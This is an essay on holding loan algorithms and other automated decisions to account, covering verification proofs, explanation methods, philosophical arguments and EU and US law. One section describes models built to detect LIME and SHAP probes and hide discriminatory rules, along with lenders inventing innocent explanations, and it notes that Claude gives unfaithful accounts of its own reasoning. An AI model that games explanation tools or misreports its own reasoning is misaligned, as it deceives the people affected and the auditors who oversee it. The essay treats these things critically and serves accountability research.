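The refused applicant may want to know how the network reached its decision, but she probably also wants the lender to answer for it. Accountability is a person's or institution's duty to answer for a decision and to correct it if it was wrong. The computer scientist Ed Felten has proposed a narrower standard for public algorithms. In a post reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Accountable Algorithms*, he calls such an algorithm accountable if a sceptical member of the public can verify afterwards that a particular output is correct. An execution check would meet this standard, at least if "correct" means that the algorithm produced the output.

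To answer for a loan decision, a lender has to detect errors, give the applicant reasons, let her contest the decision, accept blame or pay for any harm, and correct the system.

### What each tool does for the applicant

Take the applicant with a = 1 and b = 1 again. Her refusal could be wrong in at least four ways, and the three tools catch different ones:

| What went wrong | Execution check | Property check | Explanation of the decision |
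|---|---|---|---|
| The server ran a different model | finds it | misses it | usually misses it |
| The lender used someone else's payment record | misses it | misses it | may help her find it |
| The rule rewards missed payments, like the version with −2 | misses it | finds it if someone thought to test for it | may reveal it |
| She would have repaid the loan | misses it | misses it | misses it |

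An explanation can help with the second error because the applicant knows her own history better than the lender does. If the letter mentions missed payments and she has never missed one, she will notice. But either problem alone was enough for a refusal, so the lender could truthfully cite only her short employment, and she would have no reason to suspect an error. A copy of the record the lender used would be more reliable here than any explanation.

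What she needs to contest the decision depends on her complaint. If she suspects that the lender applied a different rule to her, an execution check can settle whether it did. If she thinks the rule is unfair, she needs to know something about the rule. If an entry is false, the lender can correct it and run the network again without having to explain anything.

Running the network again also helps determine liability. Suppose a credit bureau wrongly reported the missed payments. With a = 0 the applicant still scores 1, so she would have been refused the loan even without the bureau's mistake. For someone who had held her job for years, the same correction would lower the score from 1 to 0, giving her a much better claim against the bureau. If the lender rents its computers from another company, an execution check can also show whether a wrong output came from that company's server or from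 the lender's own model.

Engineers can often correct a network without explaining it, by training it on better examples and then using a property check to confirm that the fault is gone. Explaining the network's mechanism is more useful for finding faults that nobody has thought to check for.

Giving reasons is the only task in accountability that always requires an explanation. People disagree about how much giving reasons matters, and about whether institutions could do without it if the checks were good enough.

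### One rule for everyone

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) makes the best-known case for checks. It starts from many institutions' promise to decide every case under one announced set of rules. The paper calls this procedural regularity.

Kroll and colleagues think that publishing the rules is often unnecessary, and never sufficient by itself, to prove that a decision followed them. A trained model's source code contains only the learning method, and the rule comes from the data. Even if an agency publishes its whole rule, someone it selects for a tax audit may wonder whether she was chosen under that rule or on an official's whim. Publication can also help tax cheats and expose other people's private information.

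Their alternative relies on commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. If a lender commits to its rule in advance and proves that each decision followed it, applicants can check that the lender used the same rule for everyone without seeing the rule.

Kroll and colleagues apply this to the lottery the United States uses to award some immigrant visas. In 2011 the government cancelled the results because a programming error had drawn most of the winners from the first two days of applications. Someone who loses a lottery needs no explanation beyond the fact that her number wasn't drawn, as long as she knows the draw was fair, so in this case a check gives her everything she could reasonably ask for.

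Checks can also expose wrongs that no explanation of the applicant's own refusal would. If the lender breaks its rule to approve a friend, the friend won't complain, and the applicant's letter won't mention it. Kroll and colleagues add that discrimination shows up only in comparisons between people, so individuals who review their own cases can't be expected to find it. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, which describes a protocol of this kind, presents the proofs as audit logs that reviewers can later use as evidence.

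A loan rule has more content than a lottery, however. The lender with −2 in the last step could have perfect procedural regularity. Kroll and colleagues accept that procedural regularity doesn't guarantee good policy, and they write that showing a rule to be well justified is a separate challenge. They extend their method to some requirements about content, for example by proving that a credit model doesn't use an applicant's race. But a model that ignores race can still disadvantage one group through other information in the file, such as an address.

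### Reasons by which to judge the rule

According to Müller (2025) in *Deep opacity in AI*, a customer who asks why a bank rejected her wants a justification as well as a cause, because she worries that the bank may have used the wrong criteria. A proof that the bank applied the same criteria to everybody doesn't address this worry.

Not every explanation shows whether a decision is fair. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguish models that are too complicated to follow from models that people can follow but can't make sense of. In the 2000s, the retailer Canadian Tire found that credit card customers who bought felt pads for their furniture seldom missed payments. A rule that rewarded such purchases would take one line to state, but an applicant who read it still wouldn't know whether it was a fair way to judge her. Selbst and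 Barocas therefore want institutions to record how they built a model and why they made their choices. Nubank could record why it chose 65 days as the mark of a bad customer even if nobody could explain what its network does with a transaction history. Barocas also co-wrote *Accountable Algorithms*, so he evidently sees no conflict between asking for proofs and asking for reasons.

Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that a justification helps people decide whether they object to their own result or to the whole system. This matters in practice because the two complaints usually have to go to different places.

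Kate Vredenburgh gives this position a moral basis in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She argues that people have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution's rules. To do this, they need to know the rules and how decision-makers applied them. A loan applicant needs the rules to plan her finances before she applies, and to argue that the lender made a mistake if it refuses her. Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to these explanations unless providing them would be too burdensome.

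The version with −2 illustrates her point well. A truthful counterfactual explanation would tell an applicant with a new job and a clean payment record that she would have got the loan if she had missed her payments. The applicant needs no mathematical training to see that this rule is indefensible, and she could take the letter to a regulator or a newspaper.

One could reply that few people can argue effectively with a bank, and that a regulator with access to the weights could protect her interests and those of other customers at once. This seems right for faults that affect many customers in the same way, but less so for a mistake in a single file, which a regulator is unlikely to notice.

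### Whether a good record is enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. Alex John London uses cases like this in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to argue that accuracy matters more than explanation. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so doctors who insist on a plausible mechanism may choose a worse treatment. If careful trials show that an opaque system diagnoses patients more accurately, London thinks doctors should be free to use it.

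Maya Krishnan reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that people usually want an interpretable model to serve some other goal, such as avoiding discrimination or having good grounds for believing an output, and that they can often reach these goals in other ways, such as examining the training data or measuring how the system treats different groups.

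Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's *Grounds for Trust* (2018), which is about computer simulations, offers a theory of when to trust an opaque process. The theory, computational reliabilism, builds on the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Four things can show that a process is reliable: tests that the program does what its designers intended, evidence that small changes in the assumptions don't greatly change the results, a history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. None of these requires anyone to follow the computation. Durán later applied the idea to medical AI.

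A network can be accurate overall but much less accurate for some groups. Suppose a lender's network is right about 95% of 10,000 applicants, so it makes 500 mistakes. If 500 of the applicants have recently moved to the country and the network is right about only 60% of them, they account for 200 of the mistakes, and the network is right about almost 97% of everyone else. A reliabilist can answer that the lender should test each group separately. That would help, but someone has to choose the groups, and an applicant may belong to a small one that nobody has tested.

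Medicine also differs from lending in whose interests a decision serves. A patient and her doctor both want her to get well, so she can share the doctor's reasons for relying on a test with a good record. A bank refuses an applicant to protect its own money. The reliability of its network is a good reason for the bank to use it, but doesn't help the applicant find out whether her refusal was one of the network's errors. London's argument therefore seems strongest as a case for adopting a system and weaker as an answer to someone the system has harmed.

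### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin thinks much of this dispute is avoidable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that institutions should use models simple enough for people to read, such as short lists of rules or scoring systems with points for each item.

Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a complicated model must sometimes be wrong. If it always agreed with the model, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell which group she is in. Rudin also argues that the complicated model often isn't more accurate. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest to explain black-box models of loan repayment. Her team entered a model that people could read, and reported that its accuracy was within about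 one percentage point of that of the best black boxes the team could build.

The loan network supports her argument, because a lender could replace the network with the instruction "add a to b and refuse if the total is at least 0.5" and print that on the letter.

Nubank's network is a harder case because Rudin's claim is mainly about tidy tables of meaningful entries, like those in FICO's contest, while NuFormer reads raw transaction histories. The bank gave up a more interpretable approach for a slightly better ranking of customers by risk. Whether that was worth it depends on who benefits. A better ranking may let the bank lend to some people the older model would have turned down, so the customers who lose an explanation aren't the only ones with something at stake. Still, the bank decided for all of them, and Rudin would place the burden of proof on it.

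A readable model still needs checks, because a lender can publish a one-line rule and secretly use something else. The suspicion that this could happen led Kroll and colleagues to their proofs.

### Whether people face a lower standard

A loan officer who turns down an applicant can't describe what happened in her brain, but she gives her reasons in ordinary language, and the bank usually accepts them. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people who demand a detailed account of an algorithm's workings apply a double standard.

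Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, develops the argument with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess computer. Hardly anyone predicts its moves from its circuits, because it is much easier to treat the machine as a player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are. An explanation in those terms is also enough to judge whether a move was good. Courts and companies justify their decisions in the same everyday language of beliefs and aims. Zerilli concludes that an explanation of an automated decision is often good enough if it has roughly this form and also tracks how the system behaves, even if it is incomplete or doesn't describe the real computation.

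The condition about tracking matters most. Claude's account of carrying the 1 had the right form, but it would mislead anyone trying to predict the model's mistakes. In the loan network, "we refused you because of your missed payments" sounds reasonable to the applicant with a = 1 and b = 1, but it fails to track the network's behaviour, because the network would still refuse her if her payment record were clean.

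Lee thinks that human reasons are often no better. In *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality*, he cites a study of parole judges in Israel, who granted about 65% of requests just after a food break and almost none just before the next one. He is sure that every judge could have given a plausible explanation for each decision without mentioning food. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard questioned the study in 2011, pointing out that prisoners without lawyers tended to have their hearings at the end of a session, which would explain at least part of the decline. But few people would deny that officials sometimes give reasons that had little to do with their decisions.

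There are still good reasons to ask more of a network than of a person. A biased loan officer affects the customers of one branch, while a bank can run one network on 100 million people. The officer also makes her decisions knowing that a manager can question, retrain or dismiss her. Some demands that a brain could not meet are easy for a network to meet. For example, a lender can change one fact about an applicant and rerun the forward pass in a fraction of a second, which is impossible with an officer's decision. It is hard to see why the lender should be excused from such an easy test because people can't take it.

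Müller also describes what he calls shallow opacity, in which a bank tells a customer only that "the system has decided" although it could find out why. The comparison with human limits does not excuse the bank, because it has chosen not to find out.

### When nobody could have predicted the output

Blame is harder to assign than causes. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody is responsible:

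1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control its behaviour to a sufficient degree.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that keeps learning can't do this.
3. So neither the makers nor the operators are responsible for what it does.

The machine can't take the blame either, so victims have nobody to hold responsible.

The usual reply is that the people who deploy such a machine are responsible for choosing it, and that its unpredictability doesn't excuse them. Kroll and colleagues note that using a system nobody can interpret, when interpretable ones are available, is itself a design decision. A lender whose network has fixed weights has even less of an excuse than Matthias's operators, because it can test the exact network it will use.

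This reply is convincing about compensation. A society can make lenders pay for the harm their networks do, whether or not they could have foreseen it, as many countries already do for harm from some dangerous products and animals. The reply is less convincing about blame. Suppose a lender had good reasons to use a network, tested it on every group it could think of, and still refused an applicant because of a quirk that no test had revealed. The applicant deserves a remedy, but it seems wrong to say that anyone behaved badly. That may be less troubling than Matthias suggests, since people also suffer from accidents that are nobody's fault.

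Checks make it easier to tell these cases apart. If the lender committed to its weights and kept the results of its property checks, an investigator can see what the lender knew before it made the decision. Without such a record, the lender can blame the company that trained the network, and that company can blame the data.

### Explanations that need checking

A lender usually produces its own explanations, and one that breaks the rules has a reason to hide it. Yet everyone in these disputes who asks for explanations assumes that they will be true.

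*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed how a model can be built to mislead these two explanation methods. The methods run the model on altered copies of a person's data, many of which look unlike any real person's data. The model can detect these copies and give acceptable outputs only for them.

Suppose a lender's files contain each customer's age and year of birth as well as a and b. Its program checks whether the age and year of birth match, as they do for every real customer. It rejects anyone over 60 whose entries match and scores everyone else with the loan network. An applicant of 64 with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 would score only 0.4 on the loan network, but the program rejects her. LIME makes thousands of copies of her file with new values for every entry. In nearly all of them the age and year of birth no longer match, so the loan network scores them. LIME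 therefore attributes the score almost entirely to missed payments and short employment rather than age.

Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise the altered copies and tested the trick on three data sets, including the German loan records. The hidden rules depended entirely on race or gender, but the explanations mostly pointed to harmless features. The trick worked somewhat less well on SHAP than on LIME.

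A lender can also lie about its reasons. In *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem* (2020), Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan compare this to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their race but tells them they are wearing the wrong shoes. They prove that someone who sees only her own decision and explanation can't detect such a lie, because some innocent rule would always have given her the same result. The lender could tell the 64-year-old that it refuses everyone with a of at least 0.25, and nothing in her own case would contradict this.

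She could catch the lender by finding someone with a = 0.3 who got a loan. This is feasible with two inputs, but with hundreds the lender can nearly always add a condition to its explanation that applies to her and not to the other person. Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that users who query a model from outside have difficulty finding such contradictions, and that an inspector needs access to the model itself.

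*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to stop some of these lies while keeping the model secret. The lender commits to its weights, as in Kroll and colleagues' scheme. With each decision, it sends the applicant a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model made the decision, that the program drew the altered copies as the method prescribes, that the same model scored them, and that the explanation follows from those scores. Yadav and colleagues tested several versions of LIME, with different ways of drawing and weighting the copies, on small neural networks and on random forests, another type of model.

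The bouncer's lie would fail because the lender can no longer invent a rule for each letter, but the program with the hidden age test would pass. The lender would commit to the entire program, including the comparison of age with year of birth, and then run LIME on it honestly. The proof would be valid even though the explanation left out age. *ExpProof* guarantees that a lender computed an explanation as specified, but not that the explanation is good. For the applicant with a = 1 and b = 1, LIME gave each feature 1/2 with one set of weights and 1/3 with another, and a lender could prove either result.

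Other kinds of explanation would benefit more from a proof. A counterfactual explanation is a definite claim about the network, such as that someone with a = 0.2 and b = 0.2 would get the loan. The lender can prove this with one more execution proof, though it would need a property check to prove that no smaller change would do. The 64-year-old could ask for an execution proof for her own file with her age changed to 40 and her year of birth changed to match. The program couldn't distinguish this file from a real customer's, so it would approve the loan, which would reveal the age discrimination. She wouldn't have to trust LIME, though she would have to suspect age discrimination before she thought of asking.

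### What explanations do to people who receive them

False explanations do more damage if people tend to believe them. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had decided against them with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. According to UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, participants rated their confidence in the reliability of the process at 2.82 out of 7 without an explanation and 4.22 with one, and a measure of emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60.

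Explanations also made people less inclined to appeal. On another seven-point scale, the intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an account of how the AI worked and 4.33 with an account of how it had reached the recommendation. The general account reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as the specific one (0.80 points compared with 0.93), although it gives people little help in judging whether the system was right about them. The researchers found that explanations worked mainly by making people feel respected by the court, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the effect on trust.

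This is close to Lee's 2022 warning that people would put too much trust in the decisions of machines trained to give persuasive explanations. People would then presumably challenge fewer decisions, and fewer wrong ones would be overturned.

But the experiment doesn't show that anyone trusted a decision too much, because that would require knowing which decisions were wrong. Suppose a court makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them mistaken, and half of the people would appeal without an explanation, whether or not their decision was mistaken. That makes 500 appeals, 50 of them from people with a good case. If explanations reduce the total to 400, the 100 people who give up might all have had hopeless cases, and the explanations saved them time and money. Or they might include all 50 people with a good case. The average intention to appeal could fall by the same amount in both situations.

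The study also compared explanations with no explanations, whereas Lee's worry is about false ones. All the participants had imagined an unfavourable result, and the result can strongly affect how people react. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues told 329 people that either a lecturer or an AI system had allocated their university course topics. Their reactions depended on whether they liked the topic rather than on who had chosen it.

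Other experiments have mostly measured perceptions too. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people saw a smaller difference in fairness between human and AI judges if the AI's decisions were easier to interpret or the parties got a hearing. Evidence from real cases is scarcer. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system had affected the people whose cases went through them.

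A more direct test of Lee's prediction would be to put a deliberate mistake in some of the cases, give half of the participants who receive those cases a fluent explanation that hides it, and compare how many in each half appeal.

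## What the law asks of those who automate decisions

An applicant who thinks a lender's explanation is false can do little unless a law entitles her to something better. Some laws let people demand a way to check an automated result, and others entitle them to reasons. The leading court cases mostly concern statistical formulas and scoring systems rather than deep networks, so judges have faced an easier version of the problem.

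### Scores that teachers couldn't verify

In the 2010s, the Houston school district rated its teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical model (not a deep network) from the software company SAS. EVAAS estimates how much a teacher's pupils have improved on standardised tests compared with other pupils, and a low score could contribute to a teacher losing their job. SAS kept the formulas and code secret, even from the district.

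The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) a federal judge allowed one of its claims to go to trial. The US Constitution requires a public employer to follow a fair procedure before it takes away a job that someone has a legal right to keep. The judge found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right, although data-entry mistakes or faulty code could cause errors. The district didn't verify the scores either. It wouldn't promptly correct a known error, because SAS would have had to rerun the whole analysis, which might have changed other teachers' scores.

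Even with an explanation of exactly how EVAAS works, a teacher couldn't have known whether SAS had used another teacher's class by mistake. An execution check and a copy of the input data would have resolved most of the complaint. The judge was willing to ask whether the district had calculated the scores correctly, but he left the choice of method largely to the district, rejecting a separate claim that EVAAS was too unreliable to be a rational way of judging teachers.

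He didn't think SAS had to reveal its secrets. If a public body can't use a secret algorithm fairly, he wrote, the remedy is to drop the policy. The district settled later in 2017, before trial, and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that remained unverified. A private bank wouldn't face such a claim, since this part of the Constitution applies only to public bodies.

### Reasons for refusing credit

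Private lenders in the United States have a duty to explain instead. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons for the decision, or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to meet its internal standards or that her score was too low. The official commentary on the regulation advises against listing more than four reasons. It also requires the lender to name the factors that actually counted, such as not having bought felt pads, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan.

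But the commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. For the applicant with a = 1 and b = 1, the lender could tick both "missed payments" and "short employment". Both reasons would be true, but she wouldn't learn that fixing only one of them wouldn't help. The omission is worse with the version of the loan network that has −2 in the last step. An applicant with a new job and a clean payment record would get a letter citing her short employment. The letter would be accurate, but it wouldn't tell her that she would have got the loan if she had also missed payments.

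A different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps her check the data. If the lender relied on a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied the report, and she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. Neither law gives her a way to verify that the lender's computer turned the data into a score correctly.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) wrote that lenders must give specific reasons even if their model is too complicated to understand. It added that methods which explain a model after the fact only approximate it, so lenders must be able to confirm that the approximation is accurate. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest item on the sample checklist if it doesn't reflect the real reason. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of how she spent her money would probably need to be more specific than "purchasing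 history". That would be hard for a lender using a network like Nubank's, which reads raw transactions.

The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, which the circulars only interpret. The Bureau has since retreated from much of its guidance, withdrawing 67 documents in May 2025. Even without the circulars, a lender with an opaque network would have to find true reasons to put in the letter.

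### A phone contract for ten euros a month

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made by a computer alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still request human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Articles 13, 14 and 15 also entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

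For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation of a particular decision. The word "explanation" appears only in the GDPR's introductory recitals, which help courts interpret the law but don't create rights by themselves.

It was also unclear who had made the decision. In Germany, the agency SCHUFA calculates credit scores by statistical methods and sells them to lenders. The lender could say that it had made the decision itself, and SCHUFA could say that it had only supplied a number. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

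The CJEU considered what explanation people are owed for automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had found her not creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, claiming that anything beyond what it had already disclosed was a trade secret.

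D&B had disclosed a score to CK and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court held that this wasn't enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that D&B had complied, although it had told CK nothing new, so she went back to court.

According to the information D&B had given her, her credit standing was very good, which seemed inconsistent with the operator's decision. Either the operator had used a different score from the one she received, or something else had gone into the decision. Even a clear explanation of the disclosed score would therefore not have explained why the operator decided as it did.

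The Viennese court appointed an expert to work out what CK would need. The expert named four things as a minimum and a fifth that would let her test them:

| What the expert wanted D&B to disclose | What CK could do with it |
|---|---|
| the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex | find false entries |
| the mathematical formula | calculate the score again |
| the value that D&B gave her for each factor | see what counted against her |
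| the ranges within which different data get the same value | see whether a small change would have mattered |
| scores from the six months before and after hers, under the same rule | test whether D&B really used that formula |

The judgment doesn't mention a deep network, and the list suggests a much simpler system in which each factor has its own value. With the first four items, CK could have checked the execution with a pocket calculator. She would still have had to trust D&B about which formula it used, so the expert added the fifth item.

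The loan network shows how the fifth item works. Suppose the lender claims that the network adds a to b and caps the total at 1. If the lender's records include someone with a = 0.1 and b = 0.1 who scored 0.9, the claim is false. But a dishonest lender who got to pick the records would leave that person out. A commitment published in advance would make this harder. The records also contain other people's personal data, which the lender can't simply hand over.

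### What counts as enough

The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. In paragraph 59 it ruled that neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step is a concise and intelligible enough explanation. A trace is a detailed description of every step, so Lee's bank, with its multi-gigabyte file, would be breaking the law. The court's wording does not rule out simple formulas, so a lender that used the loan network could probably write "we add your two problem scores together and refuse if the total is at least 0.5".

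The court said D&B should find a simple way to tell CK the criteria behind the decision, and she must be able to understand which of her personal data it used. D&B doesn't have to disclose the whole algorithm, but it can't use the algorithm's complexity as an excuse. The court suggested it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

A lender can produce such a counterfactual explanation for a network of any size by running it again with different inputs. For the applicant with a = 1 and b = 1, the lender could write that she would have got the loan if her two scores had added up to less than 0.5. The court left the choice of changes to the national judge. With hundreds of inputs, a lender could give an explanation that is true but useless, such as that she would have got the loan if she were ten years older.

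The Viennese court had also asked whether information is meaningful only if the person can check its accuracy herself. The CJEU didn't require that. CK can check her own data under a separate part of Article 15, and if the real assessment differed from the one D&B showed her, D&B has to explain the difference. But the judgment doesn't automatically entitle her to the formula or other people's scores.

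If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, and the CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR.

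Under the judgment, CK gets an account she can understand, but if D&B claims secrecy, she may have to rely on a judge to find out whether it is true. This arrangement is sensible, since the material needed to test an explanation is often too long to serve as one. But the judge needs a way to test it, and the Viennese court wanted an expert even for a system of scored factors. With a deep network, the expert could rerun CK's case on the weights that D&B handed over, but couldn't tell from this alone whether D&B had used those weights in the original decision. The commitments that Kroll and colleagues proposed would let the expert check this, though the judgment doesn't require them.

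### The Dutch draft guidance

In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), proposed instructions for applying these principles. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes the 31-page draft in detail. Organisations would always have to make a general explanation available, usually before the decision, and provide a specific one on request, normally within a month. *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (Loredan, 2026) similarly divides explanations of deep learning models into global ones before the decision and local ones after it.

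Under draft guidelines from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), a specific explanation would have to include the personal data used, the weight of each factor, how the data relate to the outcome, and the steps the algorithm took, according to a law firm's summary, Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). Including the steps seems to conflict with the CJEU's view that a list of steps is not an explanation. The AP proposes a layered explanation, with a short overview first and more detail for those who click through.

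The draft places models on a scale from insightful to opaque. At the insightful end are small decision trees, small regression models and systems with few rules. The AP's example is a formula for house prices in Groningen:

price = 100,000 + 5,000 × floor area in square metres

A house of 100 square metres comes to 600,000 euros, and every extra square metre adds 5,000. The AP mentions three features that make a model like this understandable. It is linear, so changes in the input produce proportionate changes in the output. It is monotone, so increasing an input always moves the output in the same direction. Only a few factors interact.

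The original loan network does fairly well by this standard. It has two inputs, its score never falls when either of them rises, and it is linear until the total reaches 1. The version with −2 isn't monotone, because missed payments can lower its score as well as raise it. A property check can prove that a network is monotone, so a verifier could move some networks slightly along the scale, but it couldn't reduce hundreds of interacting factors to a few.

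Larger trees and regressions fall in the middle of the scale, where an organisation needs extra techniques to make the model transparent. The AP considers SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations useful but incomplete. Its draft cites an interdisciplinary study which found that no available technique explains a decision fully enough for the person to check it. That is a fair conclusion, given how often correct attributions conflict.

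The AP thinks that no sufficient technique seems to exist yet for models at the opaque end, which are neither linear nor monotone and often have many inputs. Many large neural networks are like this, though according to the draft, extra techniques can make some of them partly transparent. An organisation that wants to automate decisions with an opaque model would have to establish beforehand whether it can meet its duty to explain at all.

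This looks stricter than the CJEU's judgment. Opacity alone doesn't prevent an explanation if it can be enough to tell someone how a change in her data would have altered the result. The AP's caution makes more sense for a network like Nubank's. People can easily understand a change to "income", but they may not understand a change to a few hundred card payments, even if it would reverse the decision.

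In the draft, the AP also rejects asking a language model to explain itself. Suppose a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9. The AP points out that this explains the answer but not the system. Claude's account of carrying the 1 has the same fault. The AP's stated reason, that a language model can't evaluate its own parameters or training, is perhaps too sweeping, since experiments have found that models can sometimes report on their internal states. But a lender can't rely on a report that is only sometimes right, so the rule still seems sound.

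The AP tells organisations to avoid words such as "may" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court had found too unclear for an explanation. Its example of a bad letter tells the applicant that she scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". The better version tells her that the lender rejected her application and that the amount she asked for had the biggest impact. A lender can follow this advice and still be wrong about which factor had the biggest impact. The applicant with a = 1 and b = 1 has no single biggest factor, but a rule against hedging might lead the lender to name one anyway.

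The consultation closed on 26 May 2026. In the notice for a CPDP workshop that month, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the AP promised to publish the guidance later in the year. It had apparently not done so by early October, so organisations have only the draft to work from.

### Uber's missing humans

In August 2026 the AP imposed the largest penalty in this area, fining Uber 824,990,000 euros over the way it had blocked drivers' accounts. The penalty had little to do with how hard an algorithm was to explain. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, traces the case to a human rights association's 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's systems suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud and blocked them temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. These decisions cut off the drivers' income, and the AP found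 that no human took part in them.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for breaking two articles of the GDPR, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber broke Article 22 by leaving decisions about blocking drivers to a computer, and Article 13 by not informing drivers properly. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) dates the conduct to 2018–2022.

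None of these accounts mentions a deep network. "Your rating fell below our minimum" is about as simple as an explanation can be, so even a rule that is perfectly clear can break Article 22 if no person applies it.

Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. It also considers the fine disproportionate, partly because low ratings led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021. Sterling reported for Reuters that the company would appeal (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*), so the courts may reduce or overturn the penalty.

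Human involvement also mattered in an earlier case, in which drivers asked an Amsterdam court to make Uber explain why it had deactivated them. Uber told the court that its "Operational Risk team" made the decision after the algorithm signalled possible fraud. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), the drivers didn't contest this, so under Dutch procedure the court had to accept it. The court concluded in 2021 that the decisions weren't fully automated and that Uber owed no information about the algorithm. An appeal court granted most of the drivers' requests in 2023, but the first ruling had shown how companies could try to avoid Article 22. A lender could have an employee approve each of the network's refusals in a few seconds and argue that the article no longer applied.

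### Article 86 and the American states

The EU's AI Act narrows this loophole. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human makes the final choice. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The same rule applies to deep networks and simpler AI systems.

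AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that the right in Article 86 applies only where the person has no such right under other EU law, such as the GDPR, and only to systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act. Those areas include assessing people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. Article 86 also does not give the person a way to check that the system computed its output correctly.

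It is less clear when she can use it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that amendments had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties and was originally due to apply from August 2026. One could argue that it already applies, or that it has nothing to apply to until the rules that define a high-risk system take effect, which for Annex III would be in December 2027.

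California and Colorado have rules on automated decisions due in 2027. California will require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions to tell people who ask how it processed their information to produce an output about them, and how the business used that output. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, called for the principal reasons behind an adverse decision, including how far and in what way the AI system contributed. The state has since postponed its rules. Both states' provisions call for an explanation that the person affected has to take largely on trust.

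### Whether these rights can work

One objection is that engineers can't deliver what the law requires. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, from Tech Policy Press, explains that a lender can follow a decision tree's path from income and credit history to the result, but has to use methods such as Shapley values and LIME for large models. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) notes that scholars doubt such a right can be enforced in practice, because the models are complex and their processes are hard to put into words.

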